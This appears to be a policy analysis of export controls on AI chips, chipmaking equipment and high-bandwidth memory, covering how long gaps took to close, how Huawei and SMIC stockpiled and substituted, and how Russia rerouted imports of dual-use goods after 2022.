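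The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported a bill to give it explicit power over remote access, which passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule without such a law. Legal doubts may therefore explain some of the delay. But BIS eventually issued the rule under its existing powers, which suggests that the missing law was not the main obstacle.

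### The intervals compared

| Gap | Starting point | Remedy in force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese chipmaking machines | US rule, October 2022 | July 2023 | 9 months |
| Dutch DUV machines | US rule, October 2022 | September 2023 | 11 months |
| A800 and H800 | US rule, October 2022 | November 2023 | 13 months |
| H20 | US rule, October 2023 | Spring 2025 | About 18 months |
| HBM | US rule, October 2022 | December 2024 | 26 months |
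| Remote access | Press report, March 2023 | November 2026 | 44 months |
| Unlisted subsidiaries | Start of the Entity List, 1997 | September 2025, suspended after six weeks | 28 years |

Most of these intervals start with the rule that left the gap, because it is hard to establish when officials learned of the gap. This overstates their reaction time if they noticed late. Only the remote access interval starts from a public description of the gap.

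A more serious bias in the opposite direction is that the table includes only gaps for which a government eventually wrote a remedy, and leaves out those still open. For example, Dutch and Japanese engineers may still service machines in Chinese factories that American engineers had to leave in October 2022. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to stop this. An average of the table would therefore probably underestimate how long gaps take to close. For a new control, it seems reasonable to assume that at least one important gap will stay open for a year or more.

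### Why closing a gap takes so long

One rule gives a rough idea of how long BIS needs once the president has decided. On 8 December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and the rule that Pillsbury described appeared 38 days later, on 15 January 2026. The rule took some work to write because it set conditions and technical limits. But it loosened a control, which required no help from allies and pleased the company most affected. The remaining months in the table must come largely from other causes.

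Staffing is one limit on how quickly BIS can write rules. According to CSIS, the agency has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, and few of them write regulations. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) reports that lawyers who deal with the regulation writers found them hard to reach for two weeks before the October 2022 rule. A small office can probably prepare only one large rule at a time, and it depends on exporters to check their own customers in the meantime.

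Getting allies to agree adds time, but a control that binds only Americans may move the business elsewhere. Raimondo said she had to be sure that China could not buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe. The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule to cover Dutch and Japanese machines at once, but it preferred to negotiate. It kept that preference in its December 2024 rules, which exempt exports from countries that adopt equivalent controls.

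Companies slow the process by finding new ways around the rules and by arguing for looser ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, personally lobbied Trump to ease the limits on sales to China, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). An election can also undo a finished rule. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of limits on chip exports that was due to take effect in May. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but formally withdrew it only in November 2026.

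Since 2025, trade bargaining has probably affected the timing of new controls most. BIS updated its chip controls every year from 2022 to 2024, but ChinaTalk judged that, as of mid-2026, it had not substantively tightened them since December 2024. The Affiliates Rule already had a legal text, an existing Treasury rule as a model, and an effective date when officials suspended it in exchange for concessions from China.

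### The rule that followed the Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but the company says its business is lawful. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that same month. The US government issued no general rule on remote access for another 17 months.

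In November 2026, press reports about ties between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive turned the case into a scandal. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, though the National Law Review reports that he has since returned. BIS released the remote-access rule four days after he resigned.

The rule was too complex to write in four days. Congress had been debating the subject since 2025, and lawyers described the rule as long awaited, so officials had probably drafted much of it before the scandal. As with ZTE's ban, the short interval measures how quickly officials could release a text they already had.

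The BIS announcement stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, although BIS normally writes its own rules. Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood both sides.

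BIS released the remote-access rule while the truce with China was still in place, a week after extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. The release came on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi Jinping. Trade bargaining can therefore delay one control while another goes through, depending on the political pressure. A confirmed breach of an AI agreement would presumably create more pressure than Megaspeed did, and the United States might act within days if it had a rule ready.

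Even the fast rule included a grace period for existing business. Data centers already renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue.

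## How stockpiles delayed the damage to Huawei and SMIC

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but the company could still get its most important chips, processors made by TSMC, until September 2020. Huawei used those 16 months to build what CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* describes as a massive stockpile, and its yearly revenue did not fall until 2021. SMIC, which now makes Huawei's processors, also stockpiled machines, and Huawei later stockpiled the components of AI chips.

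### From the listing to the cut-off

In late 2018 Huawei and Apple were the only companies selling phones with 7-nanometer processors, then the newest generation (smaller numbers are newer). Both designed their own chips, Huawei through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and paid TSMC to make them.

Huawei's addition to the US Entity List in May 2019 did little to interrupt its chip supply. Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx kept selling it many chips that they made outside the United States. HiSilicon still used American software to design processors, which TSMC still made with American machines. Industry sources told CSIS that US chip companies were losing sales mainly because Huawei was replacing their products with its own designs. New Huawei phones lost Google's apps, which hurt sales abroad, but the company still sold 240 million phones that year.

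On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that HiSilicon had designed, but factories could deliver chips already in production until 14 September. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed and made abroad, and it bought many. BIS ended that on 17 August by extending the rule to any chip made with US technology for Huawei. From mid-September 2020, Huawei could legally obtain new advanced chips only under license.

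### How long the stock lasted

An outsider who does not know how many chips Huawei had stockpiled cannot use the months-of-cover formula directly, but the company's later results show roughly how long the stockpile lasted.

Huawei's phone shipments fell first. The market research firm IDC estimated that the company shipped 32 million phones in the last quarter of 2020, 42 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei's total revenue still grew by almost 4 percent in 2020, then fell by 28.5 percent in 2021.

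Huawei made its chip stockpile last longer by selling businesses that used the chips. In November 2020 it sold Honor, the brand that accounted for most of its consumer phone business, and it later sold a server business built on Intel processors. CSIS says these sales saved chips for network equipment and premium phones. Huawei thus accepted a large loss early to keep the businesses it cared about most running. Even so, the research firm Counterpoint estimated that HiSilicon's share of the world market for phone processors had fallen to zero by the third quarter of 2022, which suggests that Huawei had used up its stock of its own processors about two years after the cut-off.

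The table gives the lag in calendar months from each possible starting date to the middle of the quarter or year in which the loss occurred.

| Starting date | Phone shipments down 42% (late 2020) | Revenue down 28.5% (2021) | Own phone processors used up (mid-2022) | 7-nanometer phone returns (August 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, May 2019 | 18 | 26 | 39 | 51 |
| HiSilicon rule, May 2020 | 6 | 14 | 27 | 39 |
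| All advanced chips, August 2020 | 3 | 11 | 24 | 36 |
| Last deliveries, September 2020 | 2 | 10 | 23 | 35 |

The top row is the best guide for a government whose first rule is likely to miss something important. It overstates the delay for a government whose first rule covers everything it needs to, because the United States did not try to cut off all of Huawei's advanced chips until August 2020. By then Huawei had been stockpiling for more than a year, so the lower rows don't show how long an unprepared company would last. Such a company would probably have run out of processors much sooner than 24 months after a complete ban.

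The falls in Huawei's sales and revenue somewhat exaggerate the damage, because they partly reflect the sale of its Honor brand. Honor's phones were among the 240 million that Huawei sold in 2019, and Honor kept selling phones under its new owner. Huawei probably would not have sold the brand without the controls, so the controls did cause Huawei to lose those sales, but China's phone industry did not lose them.

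### The return in August 2023

Early in 2023 Huawei told investors it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, 88 percent fewer than in 2019. On 29 August it launched the Mate 60 Pro, whose 7-nanometer processor came from HiSilicon and SMIC. The processor's modem supported 5G, which the controls had effectively barred Huawei's phones from using. Huawei raised its 2023 target to about 40 million phones, roughly half of them with the new chip, and analysts close to its suppliers said the company expected to sell 60 million in 2024.

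The new phone arrived about 33 months after shipments fell sharply, and Huawei's recovery was partial. Sales of 60 million would have been only a quarter of the 2019 figure. The processor belonged to a generation that Huawei had first sold five years earlier, although CSIS judged its design at least as good as the best Western 7-nanometer chips.

The phone also contained foreign technology and relied on it for production. Its memory came from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei and was investigating how its chips got into the phone. Industry officials told CSIS that HiSilicon had most likely used pirated American design software, because US providers had been unable to renew its licenses since 2020. SMIC's factory depended on American machines, as every 7-nanometer factory does.

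### What SMIC lost and what it could still buy

BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020 to keep it from making chips at 10 nanometers and below. Officials were to deny licenses by default for anything "uniquely required" for such chips and to consider other applications case by case. Very little equipment met that description. Industry sources told CSIS that a chipmaker moving from one chip generation to the next can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its machines. Suppliers pointed this out in their license applications, which officials often approved.

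Between November 2020 and April 2021, officials approved 188 licenses for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion, and 113 for sales to Huawei, worth $61 billion, according to a Reuters analysis that CSIS cites. A license allows a sale but doesn't guarantee it, so actual sales under these licenses may have been lower. Still, the approvals show that the legal supply to a company can be large even after it is listed.

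SMIC could not get the machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). CSIS reports that ASML was ready to ship some to China and that SMIC planned to develop its process with European laboratories. An informal agreement between the US and Dutch governments stopped this in early 2020, months before the listing.

| Event | Date | Months from SMIC's listing |
|---|---|---|
| US and Dutch governments agree to block EUV machines | Early 2020 | About 10 before |
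| SMIC may already be selling 7-nanometer chips | July 2021 | 7 after |
| Officials begin refusing most licenses for SMIC's most advanced plants | August 2021 | 8 after |
| SMIC is certainly selling 7-nanometer chips | July 2022 | 19 after |
| SMIC's chip appears in the Mate 60 Pro | August 2023 | 32 after |

SMIC may therefore have crossed the 10-nanometer limit before refusals became common. Its early 7-nanometer chips were for mining cryptocurrency. Such chips are easier to make than phone processors because they need less high-density memory on the chip.

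The best evidence of SMIC's loss is how tightly it can pack transistors, the switches that make up a chip. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, puts SMIC's newest mass-production process in 2026 at 113 million transistors per square millimeter. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips has about 224 million. Epoch AI expects a gap of roughly two to one through 2030, because SMIC will lack EUV machines and China probably won't have its own before then. The loss began with the 2020 agreement, but SMIC kept improving its chips for several years afterward.

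Analysts disagree about which purchases made the Mate 60 Pro possible. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, calls the phone's chip a direct result of loose US licensing after October 2022. CSIS puts more weight on earlier years. SMIC had been working on the process since at least early 2020, and by 2021 it mainly needed practice with the equipment it already had. The CSIS account fits the dates better, since SMIC was selling simpler 7-nanometer chips before the October 2022 controls. Fuller's argument is more convincing about how many such chips SMIC could go on to make.

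### The rush for DUV machines

SMIC lacks EUV machines, so it prints its advanced chips with DUV lithography, exposing the same layer several times. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. The rise began while the Dutch government was preparing its license requirement of September 2023. Fuller attributes part of a surge in Chinese orders that summer to last-minute buying before the Dutch and Japanese rules took full effect.

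Last-minute buying cannot fully explain China's high share of ASML's sales. The share was still high in 2024, after the Dutch rule had taken effect, and many of the machines were for older kinds of chips that the controls did not target. The share also depends on how much ASML's other customers were ordering. Fuller found that sales by the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research jumped in the same quarter of 2023 after falling for most of a year. Those companies had been under US controls since October 2022, so he attributed their recovery to generous licensing.

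Two years later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) described the buying as routine. Chinese companies can usually guess what a coming rule will cover, and they order several years' worth of equipment before Japan and the Netherlands follow the United States in restricting sales. Even then, some capable machines remain legal. ASML may still sell certain SMIC plants an older model that can print 7-nanometer chips.

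Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC had capacity for about 45,000 wafers a month of its most advanced chips at the end of 2025, and they forecast 80,000 in 2027. A ban on new machines would slow that growth, but SMIC could keep producing at its current rate for as long as it could maintain its existing lines.

### What the older method costs in yield

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Printing a layer several times adds steps, and each step can introduce defects. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC's yield on its most advanced processes was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the newspaper reported that the yield for Huawei's main AI chip had risen from 20 percent to close to 40 percent over the year. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues still called SMIC's yields poor, and blamed the immature process, the export controls and the large size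 of AI chips.

Size matters because one defect can ruin a whole chip, and a larger chip is more likely to have one. If defects are spread evenly, the yield is:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

Epoch AI reports that Huawei reduced each piece of processor silicon from about 665 square millimeters in its 2025 chip to about 400 in its 2026 chip, probably to get more working pieces. If 40 percent of the larger pieces work, the silicon has about 0.14 defects per square centimeter. At that rate, about 58 percent of the smaller pieces would work, giving some 44 percent more working silicon from each wafer. This estimate is only illustrative, because the reported 40 percent yield may also reflect faults from later stages of assembly.

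Low yield raises costs and lowers output, but it does not stop production. A factory with a 20 percent yield needs twice as many wafers as one with a 40 percent yield to produce the same number of working chips. A company that sells phones for profit may not be able to afford the extra wafers, but a government that wants a few hundred thousand AI chips probably can.

### AI processors from TSMC

Huawei's Ascend AI chips should have been among the products hit hardest by the 2020 rules, which barred TSMC from making HiSilicon's designs. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei still obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (single pieces of processor silicon, not yet packaged with memory) from TSMC. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reports a lower CSIS estimate of more than 2 million dies, bought through shell companies. *Teardowns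 Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, names the intermediary as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer.

The Ascend 910B uses one die and the more powerful 910C uses two. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that the stock was enough for 800,000 of the first and 1.05 million of the second:

800,000 + 2 × 1,050,000 = 2,900,000 dies

Huawei's supply of TSMC dies was large compared with its output. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, and they think these numbers would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

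TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, after analysts found a TSMC die in a Huawei product. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, 20 months after the supply ended. They also expected SMIC to have enough capacity to make the processors itself by the end of 2025. If both forecasts were roughly right, Huawei never had a serious shortage of processors, because the stock lasted until SMIC could take over.

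### The stock of high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was harder for Huawei to replace. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. About 7 million arrived in December 2024, after the US announced its export control and before companies had to comply fully. The US government and the press had signaled the control for months.

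A 910C needs eight stacks. Huawei's expected output of 653,000 of these chips in 2025 therefore required about 5.2 million stacks, so the last-minute shipments alone could have covered that production for 16 months:

7 million / 5.2 million × 12 months ≈ 16 months

The supply actually covered a shorter period, because other Chinese chipmakers also wanted the memory and Huawei needed some of it for the 910B. Still, the one-month grace period seems to have given China's AI chipmakers enough memory for about a year of production.

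More HBM arrived after the deadline. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which two Asian companies supplied non-working chips with HBM attached. They think this particular trade ended after they exposed it in early 2025.

They expected the foreign stock to run out by the end of 2025. They forecast that in 2026 CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei would make fewer Ascends than in 2025. Epoch AI instead estimates that Huawei's output will nearly double, from 800,000 in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026.

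| Chip | Source of its memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining foreign stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues were nearly right about Chinese HBM, judging by Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips, but they underestimated how long the foreign stock would last and how much Huawei could do without HBM. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but Huawei intends it for reading users' requests, which depends less on fast memory than other stages of running an AI model.

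If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the number of Ascends with HBM will fall slightly, from about 800,000 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2026, while total output nearly doubles. The HBM control would then appear to have caused a small fall in output in its second year if we count only the Ascends suited to memory-intensive work, and no fall after two years if we count them all. By either count, output is well below what Huawei could have made with unrestricted memory.

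Even 240,000 may be too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei had not said who makes the HBM it sells under its own name. CXMT had aimed to mass-produce HBM3, which foreign companies had already moved past, in the first half of 2026. ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT had ordered only enough materials for samples by April, and cited an industry source who doubted that it would reach mass production that year.

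### How much of the 2026 shortage is due to the control

On 10 September 2026, 21 months after the HBM control, Reuters reported that Chinese AI chipmakers had sharply raised their prices. According to Mint's version of the report, *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for the 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. Cambricon had raised the quoted price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. Older products had become more expensive too. The price of the 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Two weeks earlier, Liang (2026) had reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that no 910Cs were left to buy.

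The price figures come from three unnamed people, and some are quotes for products not yet on sale. Cambricon said it had not announced a price rise, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

Memory was scarce worldwide in 2026, so the control's effect is hard to isolate. The world market for HBM was $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, according to Micron figures used in Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. In June 2026 Micron's chief executive said he expected supply to stay tight beyond 2027. SK Hynix had an operating margin of almost 80 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

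CXMT's results give a rough measure of the boom. Its quarterly revenue rose more than sevenfold in a year, while its share of the world market for DRAM, the type of memory used to build HBM, rose from 5 to 9 percent. Revenue across the whole market must have grown about fourfold (7 × 5/9 ≈ 3.9). Factories cannot expand that quickly, so most of the growth must have come from higher prices.

Reuters' sources said that high-bandwidth memory on China's grey market typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. The export control is the obvious cause of this premium, although worldwide scarcity probably increases it by leaving smugglers with less to divert.

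Quantities are clearer evidence that the export control reduced Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, up from 4.5 million in 2025, despite the same world shortage, and that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei. Huawei could buy HBM from Samsung until the end of 2024, so it would presumably have had much more without the control.

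Even without export controls, Huawei might not have obtained as much memory as Patel and colleagues suppose. They calculate that it could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory had not been a constraint. Those chips would have needed 40 million stacks, three times as many as China had acquired in total, in a year when foreign manufacturers could sell their entire output to other customers.

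The control probably accounts for most of the gap between the HBM that Chinese companies have and the amount they want. The global boom better explains the sudden rise in prices in the summer of 2026, since the control had not changed for over a year and a half. The shrinking stockpile may also have raised prices by pushing more buyers onto the grey market. Demand for Chinese chips was also high, partly because other US controls kept Nvidia's best products out of the country. The evidence therefore doesn't support treating the whole 20 to 50 percent as the effect of the HBM control, or 21 months as its lag.

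### Did the controls cripple Huawei or speed up its replacements?

Supporters and critics of the controls draw opposite lessons from Huawei. Supporters can point out that Huawei lost more than a quarter of its revenue in one year and that in 2023 its phone sales were still far below their peak. Huawei also lost access to TSMC, the best chip manufacturer in the world. Before the controls, it had kept pace with Apple in phone processors, but in 2026 SMIC could offer it only half the transistor density of TSMC's newer processes. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

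Critics can point to what Chinese companies built in response. CSIS reports that self-sufficiency in chips became a top national security priority for the Chinese government only after the measures against ZTE and Huawei, and that the effort received more than $100 billion in state support. YMTC, which makes storage chips, had more than 800 people working full time for two years to remove American products from its supply chain. Fuller found that Chinese chip factories bought 8.5 percent of their deposition equipment (machines that add thin layers to a wafer) from Chinese companies in 2020 and 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, according to Patel and colleagues.

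The controls probably sped up this work, but some of it would have happened anyway. China had set up its national chip fund in 2014 and adopted its industrial plan for self-sufficiency in 2015, and Huawei was designing its own processors before the listing. The controls limited which foreign products Chinese buyers could get, which gave domestic suppliers customers who would otherwise have chosen foreign goods. At one Chinese factory that makes older types of chips, foreign companies' share of the market for etching machines, which remove material from the wafer, fell by 45 percentage points between 2021 and 2022.

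Replacement has been much slower for the products that are hardest to make. As of late 2023, Fuller found no Chinese lithography machines in commercial use and very little progress in the instruments that find defects. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese companies together could make less than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment a 7-nanometer factory needs. Much of the apparent replacement in 2023 was Chinese production on imported machines.

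The two readings are compatible if they apply to different years and products. The controls severely damaged Huawei's phone business from late 2020 until at least 2023, and Chinese suppliers used those years to take over the easier parts of the supply chain. HBM is still at an earlier stage. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, an article in The Standard based on Reuters' sources, reports that CXMT began developing HBM3E, the more advanced version it now plans to make, as early as 2024 and was preparing in October 2026 for limited production within two months. It also reports that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Raising the yield from 25 to 70 percent would give CXMT almost three times as many usable chips from the same number of wafers without buying another machine.

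## How Russia replaced and rerouted its supplies after 2022

The controls on Russia cover far more goods than those on Huawei and SMIC. The United States announced export controls on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and the European Union adopted its own a day later. Russia's imports of the goods most useful for weapons fell sharply but recovered within about seven months, mainly because of China. Russian factories were making more missiles at the end of 2023 than in 2022. The longer-lasting damage was higher prices and a weaker civilian industry.

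### The goods and the trade records

The sanctioning countries keep a joint list of "common high priority items", the 50 types of goods they judge most important to Russian arms production. Most are electronics, such as chips, radio equipment and navigation devices. The countries later added bearings and computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely. Civilian factories use many of these goods too.

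Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so analysts rely on two imperfect sources. One is the export statistics of Russia's trading partners. These omit the United Arab Emirates, which reports no figures by product, and other countries have a reason to hide sales that might bring sanctions on them. The other source is Russian customs records of individual shipments, which analysts obtain through unofficial channels. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) warn in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that these records are no longer complete after 2023.

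### A fall of about six months

*Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, contains the best monthly series, which comes from shipment records. The paper uses data from the KSE Institute, a research center at the Kyiv School of Economics. The averages below come from its monthly totals.

| Period | Average imports per month | Compared with January–September 2021 |
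|---|---|---|
| January–September 2021 | $0.92 billion | – |
| October–December 2021 | $1.65 billion | 79% higher |
| January–February 2022 | $0.97 billion | 6% higher |
| March–July 2022 | $0.59 billion | 36% lower |
| August–December 2022 | $1.09 billion | 19% higher |
| 2023 | $1.04 billion | 13% higher |

Russian buyers seem to have stocked up before the invasion. Imports reached $1.94 billion in December 2021, about twice the usual amount. Chip shipments from the Netherlands, then Russia's main supplier, rose from about $20 million a month to $63 million that December, according to Risinger and colleagues. The French research center CEPII (2025) also found a jump in imports of the restricted goods just before the invasion and concluded that Russia had prepared for it.

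The extra purchases were probably large enough to cover the gap that followed. Imports in the last quarter of 2021 exceeded the earlier rate by about $2.2 billion. Some of this was seasonal, since imports also rose at the end of 2023, by about 14 percent. Allowing for a similar rise in 2021 leaves about $1.8 billion of unusual buying. From March to August 2022, Russia imported $3.75 billion of these goods, which was below the earlier rate by almost the same amount:

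6 × $0.92 billion − $3.75 billion ≈ $1.8 billion

This calculation covers the whole list, so it can't show that each factory had the parts it needed. The war also raised Russia's needs above their 2021 level. Still, the stockpile helps explain how arms factories got through the spring and summer of 2022.

By September 2022, monthly imports were back above their early 2021 rate. The figures closely fit the complaint that Guntram Wolff, who co-wrote the Bruegel paper, made to Euronews (2024) about a sanctions regime that "works half a year and then it stops working".

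### Why a later study found a deeper fall

Hilgenstock and colleagues concluded that imports in 2023 were only 2 percent below their level before the invasion. But two years later, in the first edition of the KSE Institute's quarterly tracker of the same trade (April 2026), Risinger and colleagues found that imports dropped to well under half of their earlier average immediately after the invasion. Total imports stayed down by more than half "for an extended period", even though imports from China recovered by late 2022 and China went on to supply around 75 percent of the total.

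The two studies count the same 50 types of goods and measure imports in dollars, so neither the choice of list nor prices explains the difference. The choice of list can matter in other comparisons. For example, the news site UBN quotes KSE figures showing that imports of military components were down by 9.1 percent in the first nine months of 2023, while imports of a larger group of dual-use goods were down by 28.5 percent.

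The two differ because the Bruegel paper used shipment records, while the April tracker used data reported by Russia's trading partners. KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) summarizes the tracker's third edition, which combined the two sources. That edition suggests that imports may have matched or exceeded the pre-war level in 2023, and then declined in 2024.

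Hong Kong accounts for much of the gap between official and estimated trade. According to official data, its exports of these goods to Russia have more than halved since the invasion, but KSE estimates that they may have roughly doubled. The gap is about $5–6 billion for Hong Kong and $6–7 billion for mainland China, compared with less than $1 billion for the sanctioning countries. The missing Chinese trade is almost entirely in chips. With it included, chips are the only class of goods whose estimated imports have consistently exceeded the pre-war level. China's share of the total falls to 50–70 percent, depending on the month.

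For 2023, the Bruegel paper was about right and the April tracker overstated the loss. The April edition had warned that its method would undercount, and the KSE Institute, which wants tighter controls, has since published evidence that the controls worked less well than it first reported. The decline in 2024 is less certain because shipment records became less complete at the same time, and some of the apparent fall may be missing data.

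Partner statistics can miss more of Russia's imports than their apparent coverage suggests. Risinger and colleagues calculate that the countries with available data supply 97 to 98 percent of Russia's imports. But analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт минеральных продуктов в РФ вырос более чем втрое* (2026) put the coverage of such statistics at about 70 percent, down from more than 80 percent before 2022, and blame a shift toward countries that do not publish prompt figures. Partners that publish their exports every month can also record too little, as Hong Kong does.

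The Bruegel paper's pre-invasion average includes the months of stockpiling, which raises it. Imports in 2023 were slightly below that average but 13 percent above the level of the first nine months of 2021. Even so, Russia would presumably have bought much more without the controls, because it was expanding arms production quickly.

### The new routes

Hilgenstock and colleagues found that direct shipments from the sanctioning countries fell from 51 percent of these imports in 2021 to 6 percent in 2023. The amounts below are calculated from their percentages and monthly totals.

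| Place of final shipment to Russia | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioning countries | $6.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Mainland China | $3.6 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Hong Kong | $1.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Turkey | $0.03 billion | $0.7 billion |
| United Arab Emirates | $0.05 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Others | $0.9 billion | $1.1 billion |

Mainland China replaced more than half of the lost $6 billion with a mix of Chinese and Western products. Companies headquartered in sanctioning countries still accounted for 40 percent of the goods Russia imported in 2023, mostly through factories and middlemen in other countries. Western firms made 95 percent of the foreign parts that Ukrainian officials had identified in Russian weapons. That could mean that Chinese parts were not good enough, or that Russia never had to try them.

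Russia replaced some products much more easily than others. In 2021 it bought static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, about equally from China and the sanctioning countries. By 2025 China supplied 95 percent of them, according to the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026). Hong Kong, rather than China, took over the trade in processors, which suggests that many of those chips were still Western. For bearings and optical parts, Russia turned to Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and probably lost little of its supply.

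Russia's neighbors attracted attention because their trade grew so quickly. Kellerman's *Chasing the Smugglers* cites research by Heli Simola of the Bank of Finland showing that European exports of high-priority goods to the Caucasus and Central Asia rose by 145 percent between the first half of 2021 and the first half of 2023. The region's exports of such goods to Russia rose by almost 1,500 percent over the same period. The *Financial Times* found that about $1 billion of dual-use goods had left the EU for Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia but disappeared in transit.

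But these increases began from a small base. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that the sanctioning countries had diverted high-priority goods through Russia's customs union partners on a large scale. Network equipment was one exception, where Swedish, American and Latvian exports drove the increase.

European law also left some direct trade legal. *Экономисты нашли лазейки в европейских санкциях* (2026), an article in the independent Russian outlet Holod, describes a study of 42 categories of goods by economists from the ifo Institute in Munich and the universities of Zurich and Würzburg. According to the article, the EU had described banned goods in words rather than by customs code, and customs officers could not check the technical details. In February 2023, Russia was still legally buying $40 million of military-use goods a month. The ban became complete only in January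 2024, almost two years after the invasion.

Russian arms makers seldom import goods themselves but buy through small private companies. When a government sanctions one of these companies, another soon replaces it. The Insider's *Suppliers of death* counts about 10,000 Russian companies that imported sanctioned goods worth more than $22 billion in 2024. That total covers many more goods than the high-priority list. More than 2,000 of the companies supplied leading arms makers. Over 6,000 foreign exporters, about 4,000 of them Chinese, sell to the Russian importers, according to Radio Svoboda's *The Insider*. Only about 300 are Turkish, but 68 percent of what they deliver is high-grade equipment from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

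### India and the threat to banks

The United States had its clearest success when it threatened the banks that handled the payments. In December 2023, an American executive order authorized secondary sanctions (penalties on outsiders who do business with a sanctioned target) against foreign banks that handle transactions for Russia's arms industry. A bank that loses access to dollars may lose far more business than it could do with Russia.

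In 2023, India sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of a class of goods that includes navigation equipment, digital cameras and basic electronic components. Risinger and colleagues show that these sales rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, when only China sold more. In July, Wally Adeyemo, then US deputy treasury secretary, had reportedly warned the Indian Banks' Association about such transactions. Sales fell to $7 million in September.

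The 95 percent drop came about two months after the warning. Sales still rose in August, perhaps because traders were completing orders they had already arranged. The tracker also attributes the drop, to a lesser extent, to Russian and Indian efforts to balance trade between the two countries. But such a steep fall in a single month is hard to explain without the warning.

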